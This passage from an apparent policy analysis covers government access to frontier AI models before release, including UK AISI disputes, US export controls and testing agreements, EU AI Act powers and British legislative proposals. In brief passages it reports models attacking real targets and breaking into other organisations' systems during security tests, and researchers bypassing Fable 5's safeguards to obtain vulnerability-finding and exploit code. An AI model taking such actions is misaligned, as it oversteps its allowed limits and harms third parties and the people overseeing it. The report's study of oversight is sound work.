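It is also unclear whether the commitments caused any of the good behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. But those six were among the largest developers and might have tested and reported as much without signing anything. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they had changed because of it. Such reports would be much better evidence than a score, though companies would have an incentive to exaggerate the changes.

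### Missing access in 2024

AISI struggled at first to get the access that Sunak had announced. Politico reported in April 2024, relying largely on unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute their forthcoming models. Anthropic had released a new generation of Claude in March without pre-release testing by AISI. Of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to such testing.

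Company insiders told Politico they feared setting a precedent, because other countries might demand the same access. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said on the record that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. In February the Financial Times had reported that developers wanted AISI to explain what its tests would involve, how long they would take and what feedback the companies would get.

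Access improved later that year. Anthropic gave AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June release. In the autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of that model, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. This suggests that some of the early trouble came from working out procedures with an institute only a few months old. The developers had not refused in principle, and AISI overcame their hesitation without legal power.

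### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had seemed the most cooperative developer in early 2024, but a year later it was the subject of the first big public dispute over a missed test. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and called the release experimental. Three weeks later it published a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. The first version was short and gave little detail about outside testing.

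In August 2025, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March release, but said that it was honouring its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI.

Google's late test probably did not breach the Seoul text, which did not require a company to give AISI a model before release. Google's position on transparency was weaker, because the same text called for companies to explain how outside bodies, including governments, took part in assessing risks. The late test also fell well short of what British ministers had told the public to expect after Bletchley.

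Google called the release experimental but soon offered the model to everyone who used its free app, so the label does not excuse the delay. If a developer can put off outside testing by relabelling a launch, a promise to test before "release" means little. AISI did not tell the public that it had received the model late. The public learned of the timing five months later, because politicians and journalists asked.

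### September and October 2026

AISI's access seemed secure in the summer of 2026. Anthropic said the institute was among the outside bodies that tested its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models before their launch in June (Quartz, 2026). Access was then interrupted, but it is hard to establish what happened because most of the reporting came from Politico, Bloomberg and the Telegraph, which relied heavily on unnamed officials.

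| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI | Anthropic stated who had access, and AISI's director acknowledged the omission |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tests that week | Press reports, and results that AISI later published |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Public launches |
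| 24 September | Politico reports a White House request to keep new models from AISI until American officials have reviewed them | A senior American official and another person, both unnamed |
| 25 September | Bloomberg reports that a British official has confirmed the story | An unnamed official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision | No immediate comment from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic |

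Mythos 5.1 has only been available to approved organisations. Anthropic had released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block some high-risk work in cybersecurity and science, as TechSpot explained. Mythos 5.1 has fewer of those restrictions. AISI could still use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the safeguards would interfere with measuring the abilities that most concern the institute.

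Mythos 5.1 was the first frontier model that Anthropic launched without giving AISI prior access, and the company gave no reason, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reports that similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic announced that only American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. The British government responded mildly, with the Cabinet Office telling Jones that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

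AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Dangerous hacking ability alone therefore does not explain why AISI got access to one company's model and not the other's.

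### The White House request

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the American president on cybersecurity. According to Politico, as summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners. The senior official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

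Neither company has publicly confirmed the request. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet and did not immediately reply to Reuters, whose story Deccan Chronicle ran as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request is still fairly well supported, because officials in both governments described it and neither government is known to have denied it.

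The request is a much less certain explanation for the Mythos 5.1 omission. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order had prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. But Politico reported the request more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out, and nobody has published the date the White House made it.

There are good reasons to suspect a connection. The official said the policy covered every new frontier model, which would include Mythos 5.1, and Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with it so far. Anthropic has also acknowledged that the US government had a say over the previous version, Mythos 5. When export restrictions on that model ended in June, Anthropic restored access for a group of American organisations "following the US government's approval", and said it was still coordinating with the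 government about partners in other countries.

The main problem with this explanation is Astra. A policy covering every new model should have covered Astra, yet AISI was testing it in the week of its launch. American officials may have finished reviewing Astra first, or the White House may not have contacted OpenAI until later. Neither company has explained the difference.

Another possible explanation is AISI's accident in July, when Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a test. Anthropic could have become reluctant to trust AISI with the model's successor, or resented the bad publicity. But OpenAI still let AISI test Astra after an OpenAI model also misbehaved in those tests. The reports that Anthropic and AISI published together in October also make a serious falling-out unlikely. The accident could equally have worried American officials, but the one who spoke to Politico did not mention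 it.

### The reversal

The Telegraph reported that the White House changed its mind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and that AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The September reports had named only Anthropic and OpenAI, so either the request had been wider than Politico knew or the Telegraph was describing AISI's access in general.

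The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' account, noted that two days earlier President Trump's AI task force had told developers they must report security incidents involving their models. So the administration may have been reconsidering its attitude to AI safety anyway, and British ministers had an interest in crediting the reversal to their own diplomacy.

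Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the actual interruption could have been longer or shorter. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption had already lasted more than three weeks when Politico published its story. It is also unclear what the White House gave up. The request, as Politico described it, would have expired for each model once American officials had finished reviewing that model. The United States may still expect to test first and may only have become quicker to let Britain follow.

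### Which models AISI tested next

The three models released on 22 September are the most obvious ones that may have missed a British test. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked them to the White House request and treated Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. Neither company answered ITPro's questions before publication, so the public does not know whether AISI received any of the three before launch.

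On 28 September, during the reported interruption, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings on Astra's simulated attacks. Astra had been public for more than three weeks by then, so the publication does not show that AISI still had access to unreleased models.

If the Telegraph was right, developers were allowed to share unreleased models with AISI again from October, but we cannot tell from this which models they shared.

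### Why access fails

A developer may skip or postpone a test that could delay a launch. This may have happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched while competing closely with OpenAI, but Google never gave that as the reason. An institute can reduce this problem by testing throughout a model's development, as AISI did with OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, so that tests don't have to fit into the last few days before launch.

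Secrecy was a larger part of the problem in 2024. A developer may worry that testers will leak its plans or lose control of a dangerous model, or that other governments will want the same access. Good security and a record of discretion help with the first two worries, so the accident in July 2026 was damaging for AISI. The third is harder for an institute to address because it depends on what other countries do.

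Some developers never join voluntary arrangements. DeepSeek, for example, did not sign the Seoul commitments. It publishes the weights of its models, so AISI can download and test them without permission, but only once they are public. If the testers then find a serious danger, the developer cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

A home government's request differs from all of these because the developer may be willing to cooperate. AISI can become faster, more secure and more useful to the company and still not get access to the model. Britain has to persuade the other government, as Narayan reportedly did.

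Of these explanations, a request from the home government best fits the September events. Anthropic was already part of the system, since AISI had tested its previous models. A general wish for secrecy is also unlikely, because American organisations got Mythos 5.1. Haste remains possible, because a second group of testers takes extra work, but Anthropic had found time for AISI before its June launch. The evidence that the government made such a request for Mythos 5.1 is still circumstantial, and only Anthropic or the White House could confirm or deny it.

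The episode also shows that a nonbinding request can be effective when there is a strong threat behind it. As far as the public knows, the Office of the National Cyber Director only asked, much as AISI asks for models. But the US government had restricted exports of Anthropic's models three months earlier, so a developer choosing between the two requests had far more to lose by refusing the American one.

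### Early signs of erosion

If developers gradually lost interest in voluntary testing, outsiders might notice shorter testing periods, less complete versions of models, more tests after release, and launch documents that no longer mention AISI. These signs are more useful for detecting haste or fading commitment than for predicting a sudden interruption. They would not have warned of the one in September, because Anthropic included AISI in a launch in June and left it out in September, with no visible decline in between.

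There is no public evidence that AISI has had less time with each model. Developers do not routinely publish the date on which they gave AISI a model, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it had. Other testers have complained, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for some safety tests, when they had once had months. AISI may have faced the same pressure, although its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards that summer lasted months. Publishing the access and release dates for each model would show how long AISI had without revealing anything sensitive.

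It is easier to judge how complete AISI's access is, because it can be compared with 2025, when AISI tested versions with their safeguards removed. In July 2026 AISI was still testing versions that customers could not buy, this time of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Nothing published since suggests that developers have begun to give AISI weaker versions. Mythos 5.1 shows what weaker access would mean in practice, because AISI could use only the restricted public version while American organisations had the fuller one.

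Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case of testing after release. Other examples are less clear because AISI often publishes its findings weeks after a launch even when it began testing earlier. AISI also has good reason to keep testing released models, since users find new ways to misuse them, so a late test is a bad sign only if it was done instead of an earlier one.

Launch documents are the easiest sign of access to check, but they are also the most easily misread. A company may leave AISI out because the institute did not test the model, because the results are confidential, or because they appear elsewhere. The documents also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main safety document for that model, on 3 September and revised it six days later. An observer would have to save each version and compare a company with its own past practice. Anthropic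 named AISI among its testers in June 2026, so leaving the institute off a similar list at a later launch would be more informative than the same omission by a company that never names its testers.

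## American testing agreements and the government powers behind them

The American government's request to keep new models from AISI carried weight because that government could also restrict exports. The American testing centre has no more power over developers than AISI has, and its agreements with them are voluntary. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models in June 2026.

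### The centre and its agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that, shortly before the renaming, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a place where companies could have a model checked and said "we're not going to regulate it". The government has since renamed it again, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most of its known work predates that change.

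The centre's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It also has to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which gives those companies a reason to stay on good terms with it. Like AISI, it can test models with public weights without an agreement, as it did with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

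OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the centre later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. That total seems to include tests of models already on sale, so it does not show how many models the centre examined before release.

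The announcement describes only some of the terms. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other parts of government can take part in the testing. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, which the centre needs to use secret knowledge about weapons, and are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements". The announcement mentions no minimum time for testing, no duty to fix what the testers find and no power to delay a launch.

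The centre is also weaker as an institution than its list of partners suggests. It has no permanent legal standing, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). In June, a House of Representatives committee approved a bill that would establish the centre in law, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The centre lost two directors in 2026. White House officials forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) reported in July.

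In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by the news site The Information. They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whose office reportedly made the request about British testing. A White House official said the move would bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. If Stoddart was right that companies confide less in a body that can punish them, developers may also confide less in testers who report to officials with that power.

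### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up another system of voluntary testing, led mainly by security agencies. The order does not name CAISI, but it gives the Commerce Department a consultative role through NIST, and Reuters later reported that the centre was part of the resulting framework. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the main provisions.

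| Question | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | "Covered frontier models", whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold |
| Who decides? | The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials |
| What do officials test? | Advanced hacking abilities, using a classified benchmark |
| How long do they have? | Up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners |
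| What follows a bad result? | Officials may share their assessment with the developer, but the order sets no penalty and requires no delay |

The 30 days come before the model's release to "other trusted partners", which may be well before its public release. During that time, the developer and the government can also choose together which partners get the model early. A high benchmark score therefore makes a model eligible for special handling but does not by itself prevent its public release.

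The administration postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final order cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing one. Another section preserves every department's existing legal powers, so the order neither expanded nor reduced the government's power to block a release.

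Officials finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official told Reuters that the tests would measure hacking ability but gave no details of the metrics or how the government would report results (Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The administration invited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to discuss the tests on 4 August. OpenAI and Anthropic had been unhappy with safety reviews they considered inconsistent, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026).

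CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass and hackers could learn from them. But the government could publish the consequences of a bad result without revealing the questions. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer whose model does badly gets advice, a request to wait or an order.

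### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. The two shared one underlying model, as did the later 5.1 versions. The public got Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, and a small group of partners used Mythos 5 to defend computer systems.

Three days later Lutnick ordered Anthropic, in an export control directive, to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

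The directive cited national security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes a concern about "emerging and foundational technologies", but the letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later explained that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

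Anthropic thought this was far too little to justify the recall. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but others could use and test the models it chose for comparison. Officials have not published evidence of anything worse.

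Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In effect, it was asking for a body that could issue orders under published rules, rather than a secretary who could withdraw a product by letter.

Anthropic then worked with the government on a new classifier for Fable 5, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

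Like Italy's emergency order against ChatGPT, the restriction worked quickly because the company lost customers with every day of delay. It also shared that order's main weakness: the government acted before the company could answer the evidence. With its letter, the Commerce Department skipped the milder steps in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid and went almost straight to the top, over what may have been a minor flaw.

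A few weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. This was more serious than the Amazon report, but the administration responded publicly by going ahead with its voluntary tests. A developer would struggle to predict from these two cases what would trigger the next restriction.

### Who receives a new model

While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it did so after a request from the government, and describes an "ad hoc regulatory environment". No published order required OpenAI to limit the release, but it had good reason to take the request seriously because its main rival had just lost its best product overnight.

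In July, the television network CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the companies' newest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report. Anthropic had previously chosen the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos with people who defend computer systems, and OpenAI had chosen the members of a similar programme, Daybreak. The government reportedly now had to approve both lists, through an initiative called Gold Eagle.

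The White House replied that participation was "voluntary", and the June order describes choosing partners as a collaboration. Other official statements make it sound more like permission. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, and Anthropic wrote of the government's "approval" when Mythos 5 returned. These statements show that the government has sometimes been willing to act as a licensing authority, despite the June order's disclaimer. But both models were under export controls, which require permission, so the statements do not prove that the government approves every release.

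### Voluntary in name only?

Several analysts doubt that a developer can really refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the June order "voluntary in form". TechTarget suggested that taking part might become an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts. RUSI's analysis says that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

The government has three main ways to put pressure on a developer, and it has used them with different results.

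| Power | How the government used it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict exports | Commerce cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew both models and improved a safeguard |
| Buy or refuse products | The Pentagon called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026 | Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and sued |
| Make binding rules | The administration considered mandatory reviews in May 2026 | Three more developers signed voluntary agreements that week |

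The Pentagon dispute is evidence that developers do not always do what Washington wants. Anthropic had refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons, and domestic surveillance was also in dispute, according to RUSI. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", according to SecureWorld. Anthropic held to a principle it had defended in public even when it lost government business. Losing all access to its newest models did lead it to strengthen a safeguard, but it had no objection to better safeguards. The two cases therefore differ in both what the government asked for and how hard it pushed.

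The timing of the May agreements is weak evidence that the threat of regulation helped. The centre announced them a day after The New York Times reported that the White House was considering mandatory reviews. The companies must have been negotiating before that article appeared. They may have known what officials were considering, or they may have been ready to sign anyway.

The threat of binding rules has since weakened. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls but leaves the companies to regulate themselves. A developer that signed it would have little reason to expect a federal licensing law soon. The government can, however,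 use export controls without a new law.

Companies may instead let the centre test their models because it helps them. The centre's experts attack their safeguards, informed by intelligence that no private tester has, and the companies get a chance to influence standards that may later apply to them. Customers may also trust a product more if the government has examined it. The security specialist Ronald Lewis told SecureWorld that taking part signals responsibility and increases demand for security products. RUSI's analysis adds that early cooperation with the government can help a company win contracts, though this motive is hard to separate from the fear of losing them.

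The early history supports this reading. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, nearly two years before the export restriction. They had already promised the White House outside testing in 2023, so the agreements gave them an easy way to keep that promise. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had no announced agreement with the centre for another 20 months and continued to release models. If the agreements had been compulsory in practice from the beginning, three companies this large could hardly have waited that long.

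"Voluntary in name only" is therefore an exaggeration for the testing agreements, at least until the spring of 2026. It fits decisions about releases and customers since June much better. A developer may still legally refuse a request about either, but it has to consider that the person who oversees the testing centre has also signed an export directive, and that nobody has published the rules for when he will sign another. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the relationship between Anthropic and the administration in July as a "fragile truce".

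### What testing changed, and what the restriction changed

The best evidence that the centre's tests changed a model is still its work with AISI, which led Anthropic and OpenAI to repair their safeguards in 2025. The centre's count of evaluations adds little evidence, for the same reasons that AISI's totals add little.

There is no public case of the centre's findings delaying or cancelling a release. The launch we know most about is Fable 5. American officials, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards before release. Anthropic cited this work as evidence that the safeguards were strong but did not describe any resulting changes. It may have fixed problems during testing without mentioning them.

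The export restriction had a much clearer effect. Anthropic shut off both models within hours, and Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. Anthropic would probably have acted on the Amazon report anyway, since it routinely repairs weaknesses that researchers find. But it considered this one minor, and without the restriction it would have had little reason to hurry or to block so many more requests from paying customers.

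That classifier is therefore a poor example of what advice can do, even though CAISI tested it. Amazon's researchers found the weakness, and Lutnick's letter made fixing it urgent. CAISI contributed by checking the repair, which may have helped the government decide it could safely lift the controls. An advisory tester can be valuable here because a government that has shut down a product needs someone competent to tell it when it can lift the restrictions.

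Anthropic also promised more cooperation on the day the controls ended. It offered the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for the testers' research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic had been doing some of this for nearly two years, and some was new. It had been discussing the June order with officials since the spring. The controls could have led to the new promises, hastened them, or only provided an occasion to announce them.

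The episode may have weakened one reason for developers to cooperate. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, and the government restricted it anyway three days after the launch. Developers have less to gain from submitting to testing if they expect the same treatment either way. The administration could restore that incentive by telling developers in advance what it would do about a bad result, and by committing to raise any objection during the 30 days it now has for review.

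## Compulsory access to models: the European Union's rules and Britain's proposals

The European Union has powers over AI developers that Britain lacks. The European Commission's AI Office can demand a developer's documents and test its models, and the Commission can order changes and fine a company that refuses. In Britain, a research institute, two parliamentary committees and the government proposed new powers over AI in 2026, but ministers still reject a law that would require independent testing before release.

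### What the AI Office can do

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Kind of power | Main condition |
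|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Access | It must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Test a model, with its own staff or outside experts, and demand technical access, including to source code | Access | The company's information was not enough to judge compliance, or officials are investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Tell a company to obey the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Order | Before it can demand that a company reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern |
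| 101 | Fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalty | The company acted intentionally or negligently |

Articles 91 to 93 call these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. AISI's requests carry no such risk.

The Act still leaves room for persuasion. Before it demands information, access or a change, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. When Facebook promised changes in 2009, Canada's commissioner could not make the promise binding.

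The duties on developers of new models began in August 2025, but the powers in the table started on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment. The proposal did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

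The powers were only four months old in early December 2026. Privacy cases against large companies have often lasted years, so it is too early to judge the Act by its fines or court rulings. Article 101 has no daily penalty like the one France's CNIL can impose, which may make delay cheaper for a company that expects to lose.

A more basic limit is that the AI Office's powers suit a careful examination of a model already on the market much better than a quick test in the week before launch. The Act does not require a developer to get the office's approval before releasing a model, and it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The office must also consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model.

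The Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever its headquarters are. That rule could be hard to apply in the dispute over access to Anthropic's Mythos, because the company offered it only to approved organisations. Mythos 5 came out two months before the Commission's powers began. Mythos 5.1 came out afterwards, but at first only American organisations could use it.

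Anthropic could argue that it had never placed Mythos 5.1 on the European market. The Commission could answer that the public Fable 5.1 was the same underlying model, and that the Act regulates models. If Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 in Europe, the Commission's argument seems stronger. If Anthropic's argument succeeded, a developer could sell Europeans a restricted version and keep the full one outside the AI Office's authority. But a court could take years to decide, and the model would be obsolete by then.

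### The code of practice

A year before its powers began, the Commission published a code of practice that independent experts had drafted. Signing is voluntary, but companies have to obey the Act either way. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply, while the rest have to show this some other way and, the Commission warned, might face more requests for information and access.

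The code's safety chapter goes much further than the commitments developers made in Seoul in 2024. A company must report to the AI Office on the risks of each new model and how it has dealt with them, normally by launch. It must bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

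Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The signatures show that companies will make commitments under a law before anyone enforces it. They are weaker evidence that behaviour changed, because most of these companies had already published safety frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already letting government testers examine their models. The code could matter more for developers that had done little outside testing. Even then, signing does not guarantee that a developer will be careful in general. xAI had signed the safety chapter months before Grok began producing sexual images of real people, a harm outside the four dangers the chapter concentrates on: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control,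 cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

### A regulator with power over releases

On 13 July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies data and AI, made the most far-reaching British proposal. It called for a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and step in when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group praised AISI's technical ability but thought its work was disconnected from any body that could act on it.

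This design would let the regulator both access models and issue orders, and it could use these powers before a launch, which makes the design stronger than the European law in that respect. If the regulator made testing a condition of release, a developer that wanted British customers would have to allow enough time for it. But the regulator would also need to decide what result was good enough, and Britain has not defined an acceptable level of risk.

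In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights supported a new oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). It was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee objects that developers can pass legal liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to find or prevent a fault.

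That is also an argument for regulating models, not just their uses. A hospital that buys an AI system can check how its staff use it, but it cannot rebuild the model's defences against jailbreaks.

### The clause in the cyber bill

The government has taken a narrower approach in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, announced changes to the bill to deal with AI-powered attacks and loss of control. The changes would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and reviews of what went wrong, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

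The government tabled its clause a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult the industry and fill in the details through secondary legislation, which Parliament usually examines much less closely than a bill.

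Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause far more broadly. She says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and punish those that refused. It could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith opposes the clause and complained that Parliament would probably have only one real chance to examine it, on 26 October.

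The two accounts are compatible. The government wants the power for investigating incidents, but it could be broad enough to allow inspections in other circumstances, depending on the regulations. However, a power that depends on a model's use by an essential service is hard to apply to a model that nobody in Britain has bought yet, so it would be more useful after an accident than before a release.

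The bill was still not law on 30 November. That day, the Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass it and promised another amendment, on whether the new rules should cover government services.

Other amendments to the bill deal with stopping AI systems or suppliers and would not give AISI any models to test. In August the government proposed letting a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier or to remove its products. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers could do this without publicly naming the supplier or sending it a copy of the order. The government adapted the idea from powers Britain used against the Chinese company Huawei's equipment in the country's 5G networks.

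By early September ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). Labour backbencher *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency.

An order to British customers, such as a water company or hospital, avoids the problem of reaching a foreign developer because those customers have to obey it. It could also give ministers some leverage, since a developer that refused a test might lose those customers. But it would be a clumsy way to get access, because ministers would be threatening to take a useful product away from essential services when they did not know enough about it. The secrecy that Martin describes would also keep other developers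 from learning what had gone wrong.

### The business committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a wider view in November. Besides the lack of powers to obtain models and halt their release, its ten gaps include:

- independent checks on developers' safety claims
- controls on training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release
- evidence of safety before release
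- compulsory reporting of incidents
- stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

The second matters because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so a law that applied only at launch would have taken effect too late.

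The committee suggested a combination of measures instead of a single law: targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also asked the government to explain how existing and future laws would fit together. The committee's account of the problem is sensible, but its programme is less finished than the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed regulator. The programme would take several bills and at least one treaty, while a short act could give AISI or another body the power to obtain models.

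### Where ministers stand

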